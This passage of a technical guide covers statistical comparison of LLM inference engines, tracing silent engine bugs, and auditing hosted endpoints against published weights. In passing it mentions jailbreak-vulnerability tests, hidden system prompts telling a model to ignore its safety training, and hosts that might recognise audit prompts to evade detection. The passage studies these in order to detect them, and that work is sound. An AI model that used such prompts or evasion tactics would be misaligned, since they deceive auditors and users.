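Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied McNemar's test to real changes. Their baseline was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in BF16 on vLLM, spread over eight H100 GPUs, with 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They used a one-sided version of the test, which looks only for a loss:

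| Change from the baseline | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Share changed | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (same command again) | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.4% | 0.56 |
| A100 GPUs | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Eight-bit model | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Eight-bit KV cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |

Switching from vLLM to transformers changed 2.8% of the results, again without a significant loss. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* had proposed the share of changed results as a warning sign of lower quality, but Kübler and colleagues object that harmless changes also alter individual results. The last two rows support them, since the shares are almost equal but only the eight-bit cache lowered accuracy (by 0.8 points). *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) advises reporting the share beside the net difference. In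 its example, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points overall but on 17.66% of individual results.

Combining benchmarks can hide a problem in one of them. For a version in which only the weights were eight-bit, Kübler and colleagues counted 577 answers that changed from right to wrong across six benchmarks and 549 that changed from wrong to right. On GPQA, the counts were 17 and 4. A test of the largest drop, corrected for choosing among the six benchmarks, gave $p = 0.014$.

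Comparing many engines creates a similar problem, because six setups make 15 pairs and some may look different by chance at a 5% threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends correcting for this as well as pairing the questions. A simple correction is to compare each of the five engines only with the reference and require $p$ below 0.01.

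### Five engines against transformers

The largest controlled comparison of engines is the May 2026 study by Pape and colleagues. They compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with the transformers library on one H100 GPU. The five models had 4 to 30 billion parameters, and two were reasoning models. All ran in FP16 with greedy decoding and a batch size of one, and the researchers applied the chat templates outside the engines. The four benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench (programming) and SimpleQA (factual knowledge).

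For each model and benchmark, the table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of the six setups:

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 | 1.37 |

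Six of the 20 spreads are under one point. Some of the SimpleQA spreads are small partly because the three smaller models scored only 2 to 6%, which left little room for a difference.

The 16.6-point spread comes from DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which scored 78.47% on transformers and 61.87% on Ollama. The two setups gave different answers to 27.37% of the GSM8K questions, or 361 of 1,319. The model also reasoned more briefly on Ollama, where its GPQA replies were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter than on transformers.

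The order of the models was much more stable than their scores. In 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as on transformers. The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B overtook Qwen3 4B by 35.86% to 35.35%, or 71 right answers to 70 out of 198 questions. Most of these models are far apart in ability, though, so we can infer little from this result about a leaderboard where neighbours differ by a fraction of a point.

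No engine was best overall. Transformers had the best average rank but came first outright in only seven of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and leaving out GSM8K would put vLLM ahead. An evaluator could therefore raise a score by trying several engines and reporting the best result. This is a reason to choose the engine before seeing any results.

### Which gaps came from defaults

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues changed one feature at a time for three of the models on GSM8K and GPQA. The largest gaps came from two settings they had not standardized. Ollama added a second start-of-text token even in its "raw" mode, which is meant to leave the prompt unchanged, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Ollama also applied its default repetition penalty of 1.1.

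The table gives GSM8K accuracy after each correction on its own:

| Model and engine | Transformers | Engine as tested | Extra token removed | Penalty turned off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek 7B, Ollama | 78.47% | 61.87% | 69.22% | 73.54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 84.23% | 74.30% | 82.64% | 75.97% |
| DeepSeek 7B, LMDeploy | 78.47% | 73.54% | 78.24% | No penalty tested |

For LMDeploy, removing the token narrowed the gap to about three questions. For Llama on Ollama, the two gains add up to 10.0 points, almost equal to the 9.9-point gap. For DeepSeek on Ollama, they add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so either the two effects overlap or the corrected engine would score higher than transformers. Pape and colleagues did not test both corrections together. Still, most of the headline figure comes from an unnoticed difference in the prompt and decoding settings.

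Other changes affected only the arithmetic. Turning off prefix caching changed GSM8K scores by about one point at most, in either direction, and GPQA scores by up to 3.54 points, or seven questions. Turning off CUDA graphs, which let a GPU replay a recorded sequence of operations, changed GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points. When Pape and colleagues made LMDeploy break ties between equally scored tokens in the same way as PyTorch, DeepSeek's GPQA score fell from 35.86% to 32.32%, while Qwen3 4B's fell only to 34.85%. This restored the usual order of the two models, so the one reversal they found depended on how the engine broke ties.

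### How much is noise

Balanced rounding noise explains many of the differences between engines, and a simple calculation shows how much it can explain.

If each changed result is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change over $n$ of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. Even if all 1,319 GSM8K results changed, the net difference would exceed about 71 questions, or 5.4 points, only 5% of the time. DeepSeek lost 219 questions on Ollama and Llama lost 131, both above that threshold. Only 361 of DeepSeek's answers differed, so for DeepSeek even a net difference of more than about 37 would be unlikely.

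These gaps persisted under other conditions, which is consistent with a real effect. On an L40 GPU, DeepSeek's spread was 17.2 points and Llama's was 11.5. With sampling at a temperature of 0.7, DeepSeek still scored only about 62% on Ollama.

On GPQA, the same calculation gives a limit of 28 questions, or 14 points, so all of the spreads could be noise. Taking the best and worst of six setups also exaggerates the difference. If a tenth of the results changed at random between any two setups, the average spread would be about 4 points even if all six were equally accurate. The three Qwen3 models had spreads of 3.5 to 5.3 points. The seven-question effect of prefix caching would be statistically significant only if no more than nine results had changed in total, which is unlikely with long reasoning.

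LiveCodeBench is harder to judge. Its scores move in steps of 0.57 points, which implies about 175 problems, so a spread of 5.7 points is ten problems. To tell whether that is noise, we would need to know how many results changed in each direction. Pape and colleagues repeated each test with twelve seeds, but greedy decoding made most of the repeats identical. The standard deviation of zero they report for most scores shows that the result was repeatable, but not that the same gap would appear on a different set of questions.

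Noise does not explain some differences outside this study either. A rejected tool request, as in Tang and Zheng's experiment, will fail every time. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), gpt-oss-120b judged the same evidence through two serving routes, with identical prompts and greedy decoding. The verdicts differed on 62 of 279 cases. In 28 of these, a verdict for one side became "Conflicting" on the second route, and 5 changed the other way. The study did not claim that the routes' error rates differed, because their confidence intervals overlapped. But if both directions were equally likely, a split as uneven as 28 to 5 would occur about once in 15,000 trials. The second route was clearly more likely to return "Conflicting", although the study does not identify the cause.

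### What a report should state

Readers can weigh these explanations only if they know how the evaluator ran the model, and published work often leaves this out. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to identify 9,018 that had run open-weight models to generate text. They then looked for the engine in the published code or, where no working code was available, in the text:

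| What the paper provided | Papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code with a list of required software | 3,860 | 43% |
| Code without such a list | 1,778 | 20% |
| A link that the survey did not check in detail | 663 | 7% |
| No working code, but the engine's name | 1,000 | 11% |
| No working code and no engine name | 1,717 | 19% |

Even the first group may be hard to reproduce, because software lists do not always include versions. Guessing the engine is not realistic either, because Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines and services, 44 of which had gone six months without an update to their main code.

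Public collections of scores also often omit details of the setup. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, gathered more than 200,000 results in a common format and found that 98% of them did not identify the platform that ran the model. The format has fields for the engine or provider and for the generation settings, and an optional file for the model's individual replies.

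The advice from Pape and colleagues comes down to a short list. A report on a model that the evaluator ran should state:

- the exact model file and its precision;
- the engine and its version, with the type and number of GPUs;
- the chat template and how the evaluator applied it;
- every decoding setting, including penalties and the output limit;
- the batch size and whether prefix caching and similar optimizations were on;
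- the score for each question.

For a hosted model, the report should also give the provider, the date, the exact model name and any version code that the service returns. If a router forwards the requests, the evaluator should record which provider answered each one and whether the router was allowed to retry or switch providers. The results apply to the service as it was on that date, because the provider can change it without notice.

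Individual scores let other people run paired tests, but saving the replies too is better. Batzner and colleagues compared published results with their own reruns and found that the published replies from Pythia, an older open model, were empty on one reasoning test, so the scorer had given them zero. The rerun produced non-empty replies, which earned low but nonzero scores. Someone who saw only the averages could have mistaken this for a small difference in ability.

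A useful summary of Engine B's results in the invented example would be that it scored 4.8 points below the reference on 500 questions, with 42 answers changing from right to wrong, 18 changing from wrong to right, and a disagreement rate of 16%.

### Testing the weights or the service

The choice of engine depends on what the score is for. To compare models, or to check a developer's claim about one, the evaluator should run every model on the same trusted stack and correct any defaults that distort the scores. Transformers is a common choice, but it can be slow. In Pape and colleagues' tests, it generated 12 tokens per second with Qwen3 30B, while SGLang generated 137. A practical compromise is to run the whole test on the faster engine and a sample of the questions on both, then compare the two engines' answers to each sampled question.

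Kübler and colleagues suggest a way to choose that sample. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times at a low temperature on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Leaving these out nearly halved the test but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 changes caused by the eight-bit cache. The remaining questions help detect differences between engines, but the average score on them is not a fair estimate of the model's accuracy.

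A reference implementation can have faults, so matching it doesn't prove that a setup is right. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy.

To find out what users will get, a team should test the production stack as it is, with its default settings. NAAIMES also advises that test conditions should reflect real use as far as practical. Safety tests in particular should include the production stack, because DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B's measured vulnerability to jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 points when only the inference engine changed.

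A team about to deploy a model often needs both tests. Kübler and colleagues ran a four-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B on vLLM, and it scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. When they ran part of the test on transformers, the same compressed weights lost much less accuracy, which suggested that a bug in vLLM, and not just the compression, had lowered the score.

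## Tracing a wrong output to its cause

A paired test can show that an engine loses accuracy, but not which part of the inference stack is responsible. A silent error lowers output quality without a crash or warning, so developers have only the wrong answers to start from. They usually narrow the search in stages, from a benchmark score to a few prompts, then to one optimization or layer, and finally to one change in the code.

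### How common silent errors are

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs that users had reported in llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They identified 28 root causes and six types of symptom. A few bugs had more than one symptom, so the counts add up to 932:

| Symptom | Count | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crash | 603 | 65% |
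| Unexpected output | 122 | 13% |
| Failure of one feature | 107 | 11% |
| Abnormal speed or memory use | 53 | 6% |
| Hang | 35 | 4% |
| Silent error | 12 | 1% |

Liu and colleagues use "silent error" only for internal faults that the engine does not detect. In eight of the 12 cases, a conversion tool wrote a broken model file without a warning. Silent errors and unexpected outputs together make up 14% of symptoms. The true share is probably higher, because users notice crashes but may never notice a slightly worse answer.

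Many of the reported faults were easy to see. Of 102 bugs that affected the generated text, 37 produced garbled characters, 20 produced meaningless text, 13 produced repetitive text, and 15 made replies far too long or too short. The other 17 gave different outputs in different setups with all randomness turned off, so someone using only one setup would not notice them.

The cause of a wrong output is usually in the engine's own code. Liu and colleagues found that 61% of the causes of unexpected output were faulty functionality, such as a wrong algorithm, and only 10% were environment problems, such as an incompatible driver or library version. For crashes, the shares were 36% and 35%.

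*The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 313 bug fixes from 2024 and found a larger share of wrong results than Liu and colleagues did. The software ran normally but gave wrong results in 36.5% of the transformers bugs and 43.4% of the vLLM bugs. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues include installation problems, which nearly always cause crashes, and count failures of one feature separately. If we count only bugs in running models and add feature failures and silent errors to the unexpected outputs, the share in Liu and colleagues' study rises to 33%.

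Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, studied only silent errors, in the broad sense. They collected 90 from the issue trackers of vLLM and SGLang and analysed the 70 that developers had resolved. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with text that still looked valid. The causes were spread across the stack:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---:|
| Framework, such as the engine's handling of simultaneous requests | 30.6% |
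| Model code and settings, including chat templates | 25.5% |
| Kernels | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% |

These shares do not correspond to whole numbers out of 70, so some errors probably have more than one cause. The causes are so evenly spread that a lower score gives little idea of which to investigate.

### The Gemma 3 fault

One of these errors affected Google's Gemma 3 on vLLM. In vLLM's code for the model, most layers use a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, but at regular intervals a layer uses full attention, which covers all the earlier text. The error applied the window to every layer. Gemma 3's accuracy on HellaSwag fell by nearly 30%, and vLLM gave no warning.

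Gu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a food order with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. On both transformers and vLLM, Gemma 3 correctly worked out that the sandwiches cost $15, the chips $3 and the cookies $2. On transformers, it added these to get $20 and reached the right total of $29. On vLLM, it wrote "15 + 15 + 15 = 45" and ended with $100. Anyone who saw only the second reply would probably have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic. vLLM's developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the misused window.

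### Reproducing the fault on a few prompts

The search starts with questions that the reference implementation answers correctly and the suspect engine answers incorrectly. In the earlier invented comparison, Engine B had 42 of these. But it also answered 18 questions correctly that the reference got wrong, so some of the 42 were probably due to rounding and not worth studying.

As with cache faults, checking the margin between the competing tokens where the outputs first differ can rule out false alarms. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a program that automates this check by comparing a suspicious reply with a clean rerun and treating a near-tie as harmless.

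The same test works between two engines. Suppose the reference engine gives its own next token a probability of 48% and the suspect engine's choice 46%. The gap in log-probability is 0.04, which rounding could easily reverse. If the probabilities are instead 97% and 0.01%, the gap is 9.2. No token with a gap above 3 flipped in Patodiya's cache tests, so this prompt is worth keeping. A handful of such prompts is enough, and the evaluator can shorten them as long as they still trigger the fault.

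GRIEF also sends overlapping requests with varied timing to find faults that a single request can't trigger. In eight-hour runs on vLLM and SGLang with a small Qwen model, it found seven faults that corrupted shared data or mixed up requests, all of which the developers confirmed. In one case, the model's unhedged answer contained a value from another user's request. GRIEF saves the whole sequence of requests with their timing and replays it to reproduce such a fault.

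### Switching off optimizations

Developers changed settings in more than 60% of the cases that Gu and colleagues studied. The quickest approach is to turn off every optimization at once. If the fault disappears, the evaluator turns the optimizations back on one at a time until the fault returns.

vLLM's debugging guide lists switches for several of them. Many involve torch.compile, a tool that translates a model's code into faster kernels:

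| Setting | What it turns off | How that part can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `--enforce-eager` | torch.compile and CUDA graphs | In any of the ways below |
| `-cc.cudagraph_mode=NONE` | CUDA graphs | The replay always reads the same memory, which holds old data unless the engine copies the new data there |
| `-cc.mode=0` | torch.compile | One compiled version serves every batch size, even if the original code treats some sizes differently |
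| `-cc.backend=eager` | TorchInductor, the part that generates kernels | It occasionally generates an incorrect kernel |
| `VLLM_DISABLE_COMPILE_CACHE=1` | vLLM's store of compiled code | The store may return code compiled for a different configuration |

According to the guide, the cache of compiled code is "unfortunately not always correct". With PyTorch versions before 2.12, vLLM also turns off some of TorchInductor's safety checks because they add about 2 milliseconds to each pass through a large model. Setting the logging level to "DEBUG" turns them back on.

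Prefix caching, quantization and the number of GPUs belong on the list too. Gu and colleagues later built a test set of 17 silent errors, four of which involved a model split across several GPUs. In one of those four, SGLang had not loaded the final layer's weights on the second GPU.

Turning off an optimization also changes the arithmetic, so a wrong answer may become right by chance. This is another reason to use prompts with a large gap between the two tokens. If the answers to all of these prompts improve when the evaluator changes one setting, that setting is very probably involved.

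### Comparing tokens and layers

If the fault remains with everything turned off, the next things to check are the input and the model code. Comparing token IDs checks the input. It would have exposed the prompt fault in Kimi K2 and a later fault in which Gemma 3 scored lower on GSM8K because vLLM left out the start-of-text token.

When both engines receive identical input, the evaluator can compare their logits, but normally only up to the first output token that differs. Teacher forcing removes this limit by feeding the reference's tokens to both engines at every step, regardless of which tokens they would have generated.

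AWS's *Accuracy Debugging Design*, which describes a tool for running vLLM on Amazon's own AI chips, attributes the fault to prefill if the logits for the first token of the reply are wrong, and to decode or the KV cache if only later logits are wrong.

The evaluator then compares the numbers that come out of each layer. Modular's *Layer comparison* gives an example from a small model with a deliberate-looking but ordinary mistake, a different activation function in one layer than in the reference:

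| Stage | Cosine similarity | Largest relative difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token embedding | 1.000000 | 0 |
| Layer 0 | 1.000000 | 0.0000004 |
| Layer 1 | 0.999432 | 0.97 |
| Final normalization | 0.998457 | 0.84 |

The fault is in layer 1, and the error carries through to the final stage. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It barely changes here, so an evaluator who required a similarity of only 0.99 would have missed the fault.

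Repeating the comparison within the faulty layer narrows the search further. Modular suggests checking the layout of the weights if the error starts in the attention projections, and the mask, scaling and cache contents if it starts in the attention scores. An error in the embedding usually comes from wrong token IDs or a wrong vocabulary. Hugging Face's transformers library can save the numbers from every component for this comparison.

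### Separating rounding from a fault

Modular's example ran on a CPU, and layer 0 matched almost exactly. In BF16, even correct layers differ, and the normal size of the difference varies by component. A fixed limit would therefore raise false alarms for some components and miss faults in others.

Gu and colleagues solve this by measuring how much error the reference itself makes at low precision. They run the reference twice, once in full precision and once in the same format as the suspect engine, and calculate an error ratio for each component:

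$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $Y_R$ is the reference's output in full precision, $X_R$ is its output in low precision, and $X_T$ is the suspect engine's output. The double bars mean the length of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

In an invented example, a component near the end of a model outputs two numbers:

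| Run | Output | Distance from full precision | Error ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reference, FP32 | 150, 200 | 0 | – |
| Reference, BF16 | 153, 204 | 5 | – |
| Correct engine, BF16 | 147, 204 | 5 | 1 |
| Faulty engine, BF16 | 180, 160 | 50 | 10 |

The reference's BF16 output is off by 3 and 4, so its distance from the full-precision result is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. The correct engine's output is equally far from the full-precision result, so the ratio is 1. Rounding therefore explains the difference of 6 between the two outputs, which might look suspicious in a direct comparison. The faulty engine's error is ten times the reference's rounding error.

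Gu and colleagues treat a ratio above 1.5 as a sign of a fault. When they compared correct implementations of three models in BF16 and an eight-bit format, the 99th percentile of component ratios was between 0.93 and 1.41, depending on the setup. In nine known faults, the faulty component's ratio ranged from 3.13 to 1,094. The Gemma 3 attention component had a ratio of 17. The two groups are far apart, but three models and nine faults are a small basis for a general threshold.

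AWS uses the same ratio, but this is not independent support, because five of the seven people behind EKKA work at AWS. A sample report in AWS's *Tensor Compare Design* shows a ratio of 1.01 for the first layer's attention and 1.21 for the model's final output, both within the default limit of 1.5. AWS's debugging tool also has a looser default limit of 3 for individual components, which the weakest of the nine faults would only just have exceeded.

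The ratio can miss faults that are themselves rounding problems. In one of Gu and colleagues' cases, vLLM added up a long running total in BF16, and the rounding errors accumulated. The ratio can reveal this if the reference keeps its total in a more precise format, but if the reference also uses BF16, both errors are large and the ratio stays near 1.

### Automating the comparison

Comparing layers is hard mainly because two engines may organise the same model differently. For example, the transformers library computes queries, keys and values in three separate components, while vLLM combines them into one. Someone has to work out which components correspond and rearrange their outputs before comparing them.

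Gu and colleagues' system, EKKA, uses a language model for this work. The model first matches the components, reading their code where the names are unclear. It then writes short programs that put the outputs into the same shape, for example by joining lists of 1,024, 512 and 512 numbers into one of 2,048. Software checks both steps and sends any errors back to the model to correct.

EKKA then calculates the error ratios in the order the components run. Suppose they are 1.0, 1.1, 8.0, 0.9, 1.0, 17.0, 14.2 and 15.1. The 8.0 probably comes from a mistake in the matching, because the next ratio is normal again. A real fault passes its error on to later components, so EKKA looks for the first component from which the ratios stay high, here the sixth.

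On the 17 silent errors, EKKA identified the faulty component 80% of the time on the first attempt and 88% of the time within five attempts. Each attempt could name three suspects and counted as a success if one was correct. Each case cost about $30 on average. On a subset of nine errors, EKKA succeeded on the first attempt 84% of the time, while two general coding agents using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 60% and 48% of the time. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, EKKA found the Gemma 3 fault in all five attempts, while one of the agents found it once and the other never did. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may need less help from EKKA.

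EKKA also diagnosed four errors that were still open, and developers confirmed all four. They were the missing start-of-text token in Gemma 3, a CUDA graph fault in a speech model, a kernel fault in Qwen 2 and a normalization fault that garbled the text in generated images. The Qwen 2 error is also one of the 17 test cases.

The 80% applies only to faults that suit the method. EKKA targets model code and kernels, which account for about half of the causes in the survey. It is less useful for scheduling or concurrency faults, damaged hardware and slow performance. The test set included only 12 of the 36 suitable errors in the survey, plus five newer ones. Gu and colleagues left out the other 24 for practical reasons, such as models too large for their hardware. EKKA also identifies only the faulty component, so a developer still has to find the faulty line.

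Above all, EKKA needs a correct reference. If transformers has the fault and vLLM does not, a high ratio will lead the developer to suspect vLLM code that is correct. If both have the fault, the ratio will be near 1 and won't reveal it. A fault in transformers is a real possibility, since more than a third of the transformers bugs that Jiang and colleagues examined gave wrong results without a crash. Before changing an engine to match the reference, a developer should check a few of the disputed outputs against a third implementation or the model developer's own service.

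### Searching the version history

If an older version of the engine worked, the developer can use bisection to find the change that broke it without understanding the fault. The developer tests the version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, narrows the search to the half that contains the break, and repeats. Jiang and colleagues counted 3,354 changes to vLLM in 2024. Searching all of them would take at most 12 tests, because each test halves the number that remain.

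One wrong result sends the binary search into the wrong half, so a noisy benchmark score is a poor test. The error ratio of one component or the logits for a fixed prompt are much better. The versions of PyTorch and other libraries should stay the same where possible, or an effect of changing one of them may be mistaken for a change in the engine.

SGLang's developers try to catch such changes within a day. According to SGLang's *Nightly precision regression*, an automatic test sends a fixed prompt every night and compares the numbers entering the attention component in about every eighth layer with those from the last successful run. The test fails if the relative difference exceeds 0.001. The developers then have to search only the changes made since that run.

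Each successful run becomes the new standard for comparison, so small changes can accumulate. A drift of 0.0009 per night would pass every time but could add up to 0.027 in a month. SGLang's documentation describes this problem and suggests also comparing against a fixed older version, which the test does not yet do. The test would also miss a fault present on the first night, because it compares SGLang only with itself.

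Once the developer has fixed the fault, the chosen prompts should give normal error ratios, but the developer still needs to rerun the full benchmark because other faults may remain. Kimi K2's tool calls, for example, failed for several separate reasons, and fixing the first would have left the others. If the paired test still shows a loss, the developer can pick new prompts from the questions that remain wrong and start again.

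## Checking a hosted endpoint or downloaded file against the original model

Comparing layers requires access to the engine, but a customer of a hosted endpoint sees only the text of each reply and, from some hosts, the log-probabilities of a few tokens. The customer has to judge from these whether the service behaves like the developer's published weights. Checking for exact matches between individual replies and those of a local copy does not work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts with greedy decoding to hosts of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the replies never exactly matched the local copy's. Ordinary differences in engines, GPUs and batches can cause such mismatches, so a useful test has to compare many replies at once.

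### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking an endpoint as a two-sample test. The user picks some prompts, then collects several replies to each from the published weights and the same number from the endpoint, using the same settings. The test measures the distance between the two sets of replies and calculates how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

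It starts by counting the positions at which two replies $y$ and $y'$, of up to $L$ tokens, have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}(y_i = y'_i)$$

The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{\text{ref}} + \bar{k}_{\text{host}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{cross}}$$

where $\bar{k}_{\text{ref}}$ is the average similarity between two replies from the reference, $\bar{k}_{\text{host}}$ is the average between two from the host, and $\bar{k}_{\text{cross}}$ is the average between one of each. If both sets come from the same model, replies should be about as similar across the sets as within them, and the distance should be close to zero.

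In an invented example, each side answers the question about minutes in three hours three times, and each word is one token:

| Reply | Reference | Host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is 180 | There are 180 |
| 2 | There are 180 | There are 180 |
| 3 | It is 180 | There are 180 |

Identical replies have a similarity of 3, and the two different wordings have a similarity of 1 because they share only "180". The three pairs within the reference average 1.67, and the pairs within the host average 3. Of the nine pairs across the sets, three are identical and six share one token, so they also average 1.67. The distance is therefore 1.67 + 3 − 2 × 1.67, or 1.33.

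To see whether this could be chance, the user pools the six replies and splits them into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways. Eight of the splits give a distance of 1.33, so the p-value is 0.4. Three replies per side are far too few to show a difference, even though the host's replies look suspiciously uniform.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with about ten replies to each. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a model that has changed) of 77.4%. The changes included quantization and a watermark, which biases the choice of words so that software can recognise the text. The test was much worse at distinguishing FP16 from full precision. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

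### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. They accepted an endpoint if its replies were consistent with either the full-precision or the FP16 weights. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity and Amazon Bedrock had the most failures, and Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Each audit cost less than $1, even on the most expensive endpoint.

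Together AI's endpoints passed every test even though the company had disclosed that it used quantization, so passing is weak evidence that a host runs the weights at full precision. Liang co-founded Together AI, and the paper declares this as a conflict of interest.

Gao and colleagues report that some endpoints were further from the published weights than a different model would have been. In their main example, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about equally far from the reference, at 0.03 each. Perplexity's replies also varied less than the reference's. In all three of its printed continuations of a passage about a book of interviews, the publisher and year were the same. A lower temperature would have this effect, although Gao and colleagues had requested a temperature of 1.

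A large distance does not necessarily mean lower quality. Differences in distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps on HumanEval. In some cases, both versions failed nearly every problem but produced different wrong code. The audit's results are also from 2024, and at least one of the nine companies, Anyscale, withdrew the tested endpoints that August.

### Sending each prompt only once

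The two-sample test repeats each prompt, so a dishonest host could recognise the repetition and send those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending 100 ordinary user prompts once each. The host only has to return text, but the evaluator needs a local copy of the genuine model with access to its logits.

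For each prompt, the evaluator also generates 100 replies locally. The evaluator then uses the local model to rank each token in a reply against all the other tokens possible at that position, with rank 1 being the most likely. The reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so less likely tokens raise the score. If the host's reply scores higher than 83 of the 100 local replies, it is at the 83rd percentile.

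A faithful host's replies should be equally likely to land at any percentile. If too many land near the top, the host is choosing unlikely tokens too often. The Cramér–von Mises test checks whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with the MMD test by replacing a share of the replies with a quantized model's. The table gives each test's power, averaged over shares from zero to 100%. A test that raised alarms only by chance would score 0.05.

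| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank-based test was better at detecting four-bit models, but neither test could reliably detect eight-bit ones. The rank-based test was much more successful at detecting hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90.

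On live services, both tests found that Llama-3.2-3B at Nebius and Novita differed from a local copy. For Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged a difference in every trial, but the rank-based test did so in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted all the text after it, and the MMD test compares replies position by position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

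### What text cannot reveal

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise a model by its style. In earlier work, classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one family with about 80%. Cai and colleagues tested whether classifiers could tell each of four models from its eight-bit version, using 10,000 training replies from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing.

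Asking the model what it is doesn't help either. In Cai and colleagues' tests, models usually named their family and developer but gave correct details of their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A host could also change the answer with a system prompt. Benchmark scores were too similar to distinguish the original model from a compressed version. On MMLU, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% in its original form and 77.8% in an eight-bit format.

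Cai and colleagues also found the MMD test less powerful than Gao and colleagues had. With smaller models, it detected eight-bit quantization less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger models, but only if the host used the quantized version for most requests. When 20% of the replies came from the quantized version, the test flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one. Together with Zhu and colleagues' results, this suggests that a short text-only test will often miss good eight-bit quantization. The effect on users may also be small, since the outputs are so hard to tell apart.

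### Fingerprints from one-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. The full test has ten such requests, including ones for a colour, a city and a coin flip, each in four languages. The evaluator repeats each of the 40 prompts and records how often each answer appears.

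The test then compares two endpoints' answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Bruckner measured 165 models through OpenRouter in July 2026 and found these median distances:

| Comparison | Median distance |
|---|---:|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| Same model, different providers | 0.227 |
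| Different models | 0.463 |

With all 40 prompts, the test has an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at some threshold it rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With only eight prompts, or about 120 requests, the rate is 10.6%. An audit with 16 prompts costs a few cents at most.

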